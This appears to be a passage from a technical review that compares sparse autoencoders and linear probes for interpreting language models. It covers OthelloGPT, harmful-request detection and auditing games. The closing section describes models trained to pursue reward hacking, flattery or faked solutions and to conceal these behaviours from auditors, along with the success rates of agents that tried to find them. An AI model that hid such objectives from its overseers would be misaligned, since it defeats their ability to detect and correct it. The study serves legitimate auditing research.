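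Low coherence is not necessarily a fault. If a concept stays the same from layer to layer, a latent can detect it in one layer and still help rebuild all eight. Lindsey and colleagues even built some crosscoders in which every latent takes its input from a single layer. The stronger evidence against crosscoders is that their latents usually matched labelled classes, such as news topics, less well than the latents of separate SAEs did. On Gemma 2 2B, their average F1 was 51.2%, compared with 64.8% for the SAEs. Crosscoders also did worse on two other models, but slightly better on GPT-2.

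Demou and colleagues' own design, the fmxcoder, builds the weights for all layers from shared components and hides random layers during training. With both changes, coherence roughly doubled and F1 on Gemma rose to 73.0%. With shared components alone, F1 was higher, at 81.9%, but coherence did not rise in the model for which they reported it. Better detection therefore did not require latents that depend on more layers.

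Crosscoders also assume that a concept stays at the same token. If attention moves the concept to another token between layers, a crosscoder does not link the two positions. It cannot represent a match between a query at one token and a key at another.

Residualised SAEs remove the copies instead of merging them. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fitted a linear map from an earlier layer's activation x₁ to a later one x₂, and trained the later SAE only on what the map failed to predict:

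r = x₂ − (Ax₁ + c)

When Gemma 2 9B ran on reconstructions at several layers at once, its loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualised dictionaries, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the residualised dictionaries contained fewer near-duplicate directions, but they explained 78–86% of the variation in activations, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. They were also usually worse for removing a misleading cue from a classifier without damaging useful information.

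The later dictionary may have no latent for a concept that is still present at that layer, so an auditor has to search the earlier dictionaries too. Even then, the auditor may miss some concepts. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.1 at the earlier layer, too weak for the first SAE to learn, and the model amplifies it to 2 at the later layer. An ordinary SAE at the later layer could find it easily. But if the linear map predicts the amplification, r no longer contains the concept, and neither residualised dictionary will have a latent for it.

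## Othello boards: simple concepts that sparse autoencoders passed over

An SAE can miss a concept even when the concept needs only one direction and is fully present in a single activation. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the board game Othello, where the rules determine the state of the board after every move.

### A board the network never sees

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on lists of moves to predict the next legal move. It is never given the board, but which moves are legal depends on the current colour of the discs, so it has to infer the position from the moves.

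Each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a disc of the player to move ("mine"), or holds an opponent's disc ("theirs"). This gives 64 × 3 = 192 yes-or-no concepts. With these labels, linear probes read the board almost perfectly, with 99.4% accuracy at layer 5 in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026).

Like such a probe, an SAE latent projects the activation onto a direction and applies a cut-off, so a latent could detect any of these concepts. If a large enough dictionary has no latent for one of them, training failed to produce one.

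### Nine latents for 180 concepts

In early 2024, researchers ran this test on an OthelloGPT they had trained. Their probes classified 90% of squares correctly and reached an AUROC above 0.9 for 180 of the 192 concepts. The other 12 belonged to the four central squares, which are never empty. The researchers counted a concept as found if a single latent also reached an AUROC above 0.9 for it.

The SAE had 1,024 latents, of which about 122 were active on each input, and it found nine of the 180 concepts. All nine were about whether a square was empty, which is easy to work out because a square is filled once its name appears in the list of moves. The best latent for disc ownership reached 0.86, on a corner square, where discs can never change colour. The best away from the corners reached 0.83.

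Other researchers raised several objections to the set-up. The SAE's encoder and decoder shared their weights, it had little training data, and it used a late layer. The network was also weak, predicting an illegal move about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original OthelloGPT. Separate weights and an earlier layer raised the count from 9 to 33. A follow-up on the same network tried other ways of enforcing sparsity:

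| Sparsity method | Concepts found (of 180) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Standard penalty | 29 |
| TopK | 34 |
| TopK that keeps a small trace of the other latents | 45 |

Training choices therefore explain part of why the sparse autoencoders missed these concepts. The network's weakness probably explains less, since another team got very similar results with the original OthelloGPT.

A deeper objection was that an SAE need not have one latent per square. Several latents together might carry the same information, and one latent did respond when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs. Such latents score low on the success criterion. Suppose that F3 is "mine" in 1,000 positions, and five latents each detect a different 200 of them with no false positives. Together they identify all 1,000, but each has an AUROC of only 0.6 because it cannot distinguish the other 800 from positions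 where F3 is not "mine".

The original researchers accepted that the SAE might have divided up the board differently, but this was what worried them. An SAE can return latents that people understand without matching the understandable concepts that the network represents. An auditor looking for a particular concept could then miss it, even if the dictionary is full of latents that make sense.

### Boards rebuilt from many latents

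Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested whether combinations of latents carry the board. They trained more than 500 SAEs on the original OthelloGPT and as many on a similar network for chess, and scored them in two ways:

- *Coverage* is the F1 of the best single latent for each concept, averaged over all concepts.
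- *Reconstruction* uses many latents at once. The researchers labelled each latent with every concept it predicted with at least 95% precision, then rebuilt new boards from the labels of all active latents and computed the F1 of the result.

In the five-latent example, each latent has an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.33, so coverage for "F3 is mine" is 0.33, but reconstruction is perfect. Both scores ignored empty squares, the only concepts the first SAE had found. The table gives the best score any SAE achieved.

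| Tool | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The reconstruction scores largely confirm the objection. Together, the latents held enough information to reconstruct nearly the whole Othello board, and many of them did so by detecting configurations of several squares. But Karvonen and colleagues needed the true boards to label the latents. An auditor without labels would have to notice that dozens of latents for different configurations all give information about the square F3.

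The coverage of 0.52 is probably better than it looks. According to Cao and colleagues, the scoring code leaves out the 64 concepts for empty squares but still divides by 192, so the highest possible score is 128/192 = 0.667. The probe's 0.99 is above that maximum, so it must have been calculated differently. If the maximum applies to the SAEs in the table, 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 of 0.78 over the remaining 128 concepts, and the untrained network's 0.27 corresponds to 0.41. An F1 of 0.41 is easy to reach, since a latent that is always active scores 0.40 for a concept present in a quarter of positions. If so, the best Othello SAE had a fairly good latent for the typical square, though it still scored well below the probe.

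SAEs did worse on some chess concepts. A linear probe for "the player to move can give check" had an F1 of 0.93, but the best SAE latent scored 0.54, barely above the 0.52 of a latent from the untrained network. For forks, where one piece attacks two others, the probe reached only 0.68 and the SAE 0.38. The network may not represent forks linearly, so the SAE's low score is weaker evidence that the SAE failed.

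Two later comparisons differ on how much an SAE's design matters. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on OthelloGPT, each with 8,192 latents and about 220 active at a time, and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. On the chess network, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the peak scores of different designs were fairly similar. Besides using different games, the two studies compared designs differently. A peak score is taken at whichever sparsity suits the design best, while the shared sparsity level that Cao and colleagues used can put some designs at a disadvantage.

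### What the other latents represent

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, started from the latents rather than from board concepts and looked for a rule to describe each one. The network played Othello on a 6 × 6 board. For each latent, Zhang fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the game, to predict when the latent was active. In the first layer, 35.8% of latents matched such a rule with an F1 above 0.99, falling to 6.8% by the last layer.

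Replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions barely changed how well the network predicted legal moves, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to be the reason. Zhang concluded that the main obstacle was the list of questions, which lacked adequate terms for 13–20% of the learned units and so failed to identify concepts that the SAEs had found. The decline with depth also supports the suggestion that late layers represent complicated conditions for legal moves more than they represent individual squares.

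The 192 directions may themselves simplify how OthelloGPT represents the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, rebuilt OthelloGPT's linear probes from one vector for each square, one for each colour, and a matrix that combines them. Cao and colleagues trained such a probe, which was 99.2% accurate with 57.6% as many parameters as an ordinary linear probe. An SAE could still learn all 192 directions, but its dictionary would not show that "F3 is mine" and "F3 is theirs" concern the same square.

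### Absorption in numbers

An SAE's objective can favour leaving out a concept even when the dictionary has room for it. One example is the "starts with S" latent that is inactive on "short". Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction v₁ and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction v₂. The activation for "short" is then v₁ + v₂, since the word starts with S. For simplicity, let the activation for "snake" be just v₁.

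A dictionary could have one latent for each direction. Alternatively, the latent for "short" could absorb the general direction and point along (v₁ + v₂)/√2, which has length 1. The strengths needed for an exact reconstruction are then:

| Word | Separate latents: general, "short" | Total | With absorption: general, "short" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

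Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but absorption reduces the penalty on "short" from 2λ to 1.41λ. The general latent can stay off on "short" if its encoder uses v₁ − v₂ instead of v₁, which gives 1 for "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short".

Training can reach this solution gradually. If the "short" latent absorbs a fraction δ of the general direction, the total strength on "short" is

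(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The penalty is 2 with no absorption, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at full absorption (δ = 1). More absorption therefore lowers the penalty without increasing the reconstruction error. With TopK, absorption instead frees one of the k places for another latent.

The derivation assumes that the specific concept always implies the general one. If v₂ sometimes appeared without v₁, the merged latent would add some v₁ that was not there, and this error would offset some of the saving. Many concepts do form such hierarchies. In Othello, for example, "F2 to F6 are all mine" implies "F3 is mine".

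*A is for Absorption* tested for absorption in SAEs trained on Gemma 2, using the first letters of words, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. A larger dictionary, the usual remedy for missing concepts, can therefore make absorption worse, because it has room for more specific latents that take over parts of a general one. The examples that most activate the general latent would still look right, so an auditor could correctly label it "deception" without noticing that it is inactive on one kind of deception, which another latent has absorbed.

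### Pairs in place of their parts

An SAE may also merge concepts when neither implies the other. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes an experiment with two sets of two concepts, which can be pictured as two colours and two shapes. Every input combined one colour with one shape, and all four combinations were equally common. A small network compressed each input into two numbers, and the researchers trained SAEs on those numbers.

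The SAEs mostly learned latents for combinations, such as "green circle", instead of separate latents for "green" and "circle". If each part has a strength of 1, using a combined latent lowers the sparsity penalty by the same amount as in the "short" example. Neither varying the learning rate and sparsity penalty over two orders of magnitude nor adding a penalty on latents with similar directions reliably helped.

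If colours and shapes never appear alone, the combinations are arguably the natural concepts. The researchers therefore also trained SAEs on data in which 75% of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. More SAEs than before learned the separate parts, but some still learned combinations, which is surprising because combinations now incur a higher penalty. The small network stored the two colours as opposite directions, and likewise the two shapes. If every colour and shape has strength 1, a green input with no shape needs two combined latents of strength 0.71 each. The average total strength is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 for separate latents and 1.41 for combined ones. At least some of these SAEs had therefore probably converged to a solution that was not the best available.

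The experiment is a special case because it has exactly as many combinations as parts. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 parts but 100 combinations, each rare, and the researchers expect that SAEs would then find the parts. Othello has far more possible boards than any dictionary has latents, but some groups of neighbouring squares often share a colour, and an SAE can benefit from a latent for such a group.

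### Too few active latents

The number of latents allowed to be active at once, known as L0, also affects which concepts an SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a right value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong directions. Researchers often treat L0 instead as a free choice between a simpler description and a more accurate one.

The first experiment used artificial activations built from five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. The first concept tended to occur with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five directions exactly. When training started from this correct solution with L0 set to 1.8, the SAE moved away from it and mixed some of the first concept's direction into the latents for the other four. When the first concept instead tended to be absent if the others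 were present, the SAE mixed in its direction with a negative sign. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

A larger test used 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. An SAE that can't use enough latents to represent every concept present reduces its error by mixing into each latent a little of the concepts that usually occur with it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that below the right L0, small changes to the correct dictionary can always lower the expected error, so training moves away from it. Researchers who compare SAEs by reconstruction at a low L0 would therefore reject the correct one.

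Setting L0 too high also mixed concepts, but many latents stayed correct, and lowering L0 to 11 during training corrected the rest. When L0 started too low and was later raised to 11, the SAEs kept many wrong latents.

Nobody knows how many concepts are present in a real model, so the researchers used an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents, which rises when latents share mixed-in directions. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the right L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes restricted to a few latents worked best near that value. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

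The estimate of 200 is rough, because the measure was nearly flat over a wide range in one Gemma layer. A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others. The artificial data in the main experiments was unusually simple, with all concepts at right angles and one latent available for each. L0 also doesn't obviously explain the first Othello result. That SAE had about 122 active latents, more than the 64 needed to give each square's state with one latent, although OthelloGPT also represents other things, such as legal moves.

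### When directions overlap

An SAE can also lose concepts because their directions are not at right angles. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived what it recovers in that case. If x lists the true strengths of the concepts and the columns of W are their directions, the activation is Wx. An optimal SAE then returns

z = σ(WᵀWx)

Each entry of z is a concept's own strength plus interference from the others, with negative values set to zero. Suppose three concepts have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, while the second and third point in opposite directions along another. The activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second concept, the strongest of the three, is returned at a fifth of its true strength, and the third is not detected.

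Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation as the strengths in this example, so no tool could tell the two cases apart, and the example is not really a failure of the SAE. In a second example from Cui and colleagues, three concepts with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 point 120° apart in a plane, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Again, the activation does not determine the original strengths. But a search for the sparsest exact description would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the SAE loses a concept that a better encoder could have kept.

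Cui and colleagues proved that an SAE fully recovers concepts' true strengths when they are so rare that two are almost never present together, since there is then nothing to interfere. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAE recovered 50 concepts with 11 present at a time, which is consistent with this result because the concepts' directions did not overlap.

The formula assumes that the encoder and decoder share their weights, that there are no offsets and no sparsity penalty, and that concepts occur independently. It also assumes that overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as researchers have observed in toy models. Absorption and composition cannot explain the losses under these assumptions, since both arise from concepts that occur together or from pressure towards sparsity. The formula probably explains little of the Othello result. Linear probes recover OthelloGPT's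 board almost perfectly, so interference between the directions cannot have destroyed much of the information.

As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues gave dimensions that several concepts share less weight in the reconstruction loss. On the language model Pythia-160M, this made another model an average of 3.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting a latent's activity from a description. The latents became easier to describe, but this does not show that the SAE recovered more of the network's concepts.

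## Harmful requests: labelled probes against sparse autoencoders

Probes also beat SAEs at detecting whether a user wants help causing harm. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two tools on this task in 2025. They had put a lot of work into SAEs and thought SAEs might have an advantage on unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The researchers took harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from the Alpaca collection. To some harmful requests they added jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also made some requests harmless without changing the original text, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The training set had 4,046 prompts. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and ways of making requests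 harmless that did not appear in training.

A linear probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on new prompts of the familiar kinds and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers also trained SAE probes, which are linear classifiers that use only the strengths of a few latents, chosen using the labels. A single latent could not separate even the training prompts. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

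Part of the problem was that the SAEs had discarded relevant information. When the researchers trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Probes that used only the token that ends the user's message did about as well as those that used the whole prompt. A single latent could therefore have represented harmful intent, but none represented it well. Smith and colleagues suggest two main explanations. The SAEs may have failed to learn the concept, or Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combined many others, such as violence and danger. Either way, they took the result as evidence against SAEs as a practical tool. This result and negative results from other groups led them to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

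The comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. One latent that separated the two original collections well seemed to detect question marks, and from this the researchers learned that only Alpaca contained questions. They fixed this and similar flaws before the final test, so the linear probe could not use them either.

### The same contest on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. The researchers used validation data to choose the best method for each task, first from five ordinary methods and then with SAE probes added. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

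The researchers then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, flipping the labels of up to half the examples, or testing on a different kind of text. SAE probes had no average advantage under any of these conditions.

A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent was not active on the French phrase at all. An auditor who checked only the latent's most active English examples would have no reason to suspect that it missed the French phrase.

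Whether SAE probes seem to outperform ordinary probes also depends on how strong the ordinary probes are. When both kinds used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. When the ordinary probes could also use all tokens, through a learned attention mechanism, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, concludes that the comparison method explains part of the disagreement between studies, but that the studies also differ in their choice of tokens, latents and classifiers.

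Newer results also mostly favour probes over SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations built from known concepts, linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 and the best SAE about 0.88. In another artificial test, reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true concepts. The pattern also appears outside language, in the physics model studied in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026). A probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction of a neutrino with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the researchers' tests for that quantity.

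### Dictionaries built from labels

It is hard to compare a probe fairly with an SAE because one produces a classifier and the other a dictionary. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used labels to build a dictionary instead of a classifier. They studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

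They described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, the dictionary has one direction:

u(recipient = Mary) = average activation when the recipient is Mary − average activation overall

Adding the three relevant directions to the overall average approximates the activation for any sentence. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted one direction and added another. They counted the edit as successful if GPT-2 predicted the same word as it did with an activation from a real sentence about Anna.

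For the SAEs, they allowed changes to two latents and, in one version of the test, chose whichever latents brought the activation closest to the target. An SAE could therefore do well even if its latents did not match the three attributes. Standard SAEs did much worse than the labelled dictionary, but two newer designs, TopK and gated SAEs, were competitive with it. This partly reversed Makelov and colleagues' 2024 finding that SAEs fell short.

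However, the competitive SAEs had been trained only on sentences of this kind, whereas an auditor would usually have SAEs trained on general text. In a second task, TopK SAEs trained on a small model's general training data did not match the labelled dictionary even with eight latents changed.

With the labelled dictionary, the researchers also found that an SAE can miss a concept because a slightly stronger one shares its activation. At one point in the network, the activation contains both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and GPT-2 uses both. Depending on the training settings, the SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85% of the recipients' names, but for no more than 10% of the repeated names. The directions for the repeated names were slightly shorter, and when the researchers weakened the recipients' directions, the SAEs learned more of the repeated names.

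### Concepts nobody thought to label

All these comparisons start from a concept that someone has already named and labelled. Defenders of SAEs mainly argue that SAEs can find concepts nobody thought to look for, which probes cannot do. They also question whether the comparisons are a good test of SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that uses a few understandable concepts need not generalise better than one that uses everything.

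A reader's comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni and Engels, gives two reasons why an SAE probe might score lower than an ordinary probe. The task may depend on many simple concepts, or on one that the model doesn't represent linearly at the layer tested. In either case, an ordinary probe can add up many weak clues, but an SAE probe limited to a few latents cannot. These are good reasons not to treat a low score as proof of a bad dictionary. But if the dictionary has no usable latent for harmful intent, an auditor who needs to detect it has the same problem whether the dictionary is bad or the model divides the concept up differently.

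There is some evidence that sparse autoencoders can help researchers discover problems in datasets. In a task that involved telling ChatGPT's writing from people's, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents was active mainly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts ended with a full stop more often, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about writing style. Another latent, for ungrammatical text, led them to suspect errors in a well-known grammar dataset, and the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels.

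The researchers could also find both flaws with ordinary probes, for example by running a probe over a large collection of text and looking at the tokens that activated it most. According to the post, this took considerably more work and might miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest clue. The researchers also used labels to guide the search in every case, looking first at the latents that best separated the two classes.

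Without labels, an auditor has to rely on descriptions of the latents, and these can be wrong. One latent detected Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) provides a better test of the defence, because its detectors learn only from safe text and flag anything unusual. An ordinary probe can't be trained this way, since it needs both safe and unsafe examples. Using SAE latents instead of the original activations raised one detector's average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. Even then, it would rank a safe text as more suspicious than an unsafe one about a fifth of the time. Detectors like this also don't identify what is wrong with the text they flag.

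A probe may need very few examples of the rarer class. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones. The five best probes had an average AUROC 0.045 higher than when trained on equal numbers of each. The gain was 0.055 in a similar test on dishonest answers. An auditor might therefore need only a handful of examples of a problem, but would have to suspect the problem before collecting them.

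### What a probe's score leaves open

A probe can also detect something slightly different from what the researcher intended. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a toxicity probe's confidence largely to a few features from the model's earliest layer, including ones for derogatory words. Such a probe might miss a politely worded threat. Truth probes trained on affirmative sentences can misjudge negated ones. Safety probes often work well on new data. Those in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) beat several dedicated safety models on a dataset the probes were not trained on. But *Geometry-Lite* (2026) cites a study in which performance dropped substantially when an entire dataset was held out of training, so the near-perfect result on harmful intent may not carry over to other prompts.

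A high score may also reflect what the probe has memorised. Researchers check this with a control task, in which they give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The network has no reason to represent random labels, so any success comes from the probe's ability to learn them word by word. The useful quantity is

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

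If a probe for nouns and verbs reaches 95% accuracy but also reaches 90% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, so the 95% is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. A small linear probe can usually memorise less than a deep one.

High selectivity still does not show that the network uses the information, as with the models that encoded tense even though it could not help them. Scores also do not show which of two concepts matters more. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes on a speech model identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, but the two tasks use different sets of labels, so the figures are not directly comparable. To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to intervene, as Makelov and colleagues did when they changed the direction representing the recipient and checked GPT-2's next word.

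### Exactly one of two features

A linear probe can miss a concept even when the network represents everything needed to work it out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a user's message and the chatbot's instructions are in different languages, where each is in English or French. The network has one direction for a, which is 1 if the message is in French, and another for b, which is 1 if the instructions are in French. The languages differ when exactly one of a and b is 1, a combination called exclusive-or, or XOR.

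A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c and answers "yes" if the result is above zero.

| a | b | Do the languages differ? | Linear probe's score | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | c | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ + c | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ + c | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ + c | 0 |

The scores in the two "yes" rows add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores in the two "no" rows. To get every case right, the probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second not to be, which is impossible because they are equal. It can get at most three of the four cases right. But if the network has already multiplied a by b and represents the product along another direction, a linear probe can compute the last column and get all four right.

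A probe with a hidden layer could do the multiplication itself, but its success would not show that the network had done so. A single SAE latent has the same limitation as a linear probe, although two latents could cover the two "yes" cases separately.

Language models sometimes compute such combinations. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation that they often have directions for the XOR of two features. In one experiment, a researcher gave LLaMA-2-13B statements that began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", half of which contained the word "not". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, though the model has no obvious use for this fact. After the researcher shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than the 75% accuracy possible without an XOR direction. The combination therefore depends on what the model learned in training.

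These extra directions can make probes less reliable. Suppose the auditor trains a probe for a using only examples in which b is 0. In those examples, a and the XOR are always equal. If the network represents both equally strongly, the probe gives them equal weight, and its score is proportional to

a + XOR(a, b)

The feature b is unrelated to a and never varied during training. When b is 1, the XOR equals 1 − a, so the sum is always 1 and the probe can no longer detect a.

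In practice, probes often generalise much better than this. *Compressed Computation* offers an explanation based on a small artificial network, where the largest weight needed to read the XOR was 13.3, compared with 4 for the plain feature. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it favours the plain feature.

### Synonyms, opposites and broader terms

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, applied probes and SAEs to the same four relations between words: synonymy ("happy" and "joyful"), antonymy ("happy" and "sad"), hypernymy and hyponymy. In hypernymy the second word is more general than the first, as in "dog" and "animal". In hyponymy it is more specific, as in "dog" and "beagle".

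The researchers collected 1,000 word pairs for each relation and 1,000 unrelated pairs, and put them in neutral sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal". They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained linear probes to distinguish the five classes, for which chance accuracy was 20%. They also trained a probe on SAE latents and selected the latents with the largest weights for each relation. They added these latents to unrelated pairs to test whether the pairs would then appear to have the relation, and switched them off in related pairs to test whether the probe depended on them. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

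| Relation | Best accuracy of a linear probe | Net share of unrelated pairs switched to the relation | Share of related pairs no longer recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 98% | 79% | 62% |
| Hyponymy | 84% | 75% | 41% |
| Hypernymy | 75% | 69% | 35% |
| Synonymy | 74% | 66% | 24% |

Randomly chosen latents had less than a tenth of the effect. In GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia-70M, even the selected latents had little effect.

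The interventions changed 256 of the 32,768 latents at once. The researchers chose this number because smaller sets produced less than 90% of the effect of the largest set they allowed, which had 327 latents. The dictionary therefore contained information about the relations, but it was spread over many latents, which the researchers could pick out only with labels. They did not report whether any single latent matched a relation, so the study does not show how much an auditor could have found without labels.

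It also does not show that Llama uses these latents. The researchers selected them for their weight in a probe and then measured how they affected the probe's answers, not the words Llama produced. Diera and Scherp acknowledge this limit. A stronger test would be to add the antonymy latents and check whether Llama then completes a sentence with an opposite.

Reversing the words tested whether the probes had learned the direction of a relation. If "dog" and "animal" count as hypernymy, "animal" and "dog" should count as hyponymy. The best probe accuracy for Llama fell from 88% to 81% for hypernymy and from 89% to 65% for hyponymy. The probes used an average over the sentence, so they could distinguish the two orders only if the words' activations depended on order. Llama had therefore encoded the order, but the probes recovered it less well for hyponymy.

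The probes also depended on the wording. With the new sentence "A occurs with B", average accuracy across layers fell from 72% to 47%, though it remained high in the best layer. Diera and Scherp concluded that the information was still present but the probes extracted it poorly.

Both tools did worst on synonymy, but this is weak evidence that Llama represents it poorly. Both are linear, and a probe selected the latents, so they could easily miss the same information. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) found fairly clear geometric patterns for hypernymy and hyponymy in three language models but none for synonymy, which gives some independent support for the idea that synonymy is poorly represented.

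## Audits of models with a planted secret

An auditor often has no labels and no particular concept in mind. Researchers test tools under these conditions by training a secret into a model and asking people or AI agents to find it. These exercises, called auditing games, show how often a search for an unknown concept succeeds. An auditor needs an estimate of that rate to judge how strongly a failed search suggests that there is nothing to find.

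### Anthropic's 2025 game

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. It trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, in which a model aims for whatever its training rewards, even where people do not want it. The training data included documents describing this behaviour, and further training taught the model to conceal its objective. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

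A team cannot replay the game once it knows the answer, so Anthropic later had AI agents play it many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes these agents, which could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. In one run, an agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

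Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning the game. The result is good evidence that looking inside a model can help find an objective nobody has named. It doesn't show how much SAEs would have contributed without the training data, which outside auditors often lack. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

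### Fourteen hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools one at a time on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or presenting faked solutions to impossible programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 documents describing it. Before the researchers trained all 56 models not to confess, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9%. The training against confessing used a method called KTO for half of the models and a weaker method for the rest.

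The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the audited model in every test and had one extra tool in most. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table gives success rates averaged over all the audited models, with 16 runs for each pairing of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
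| Raw text completion, many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, many prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

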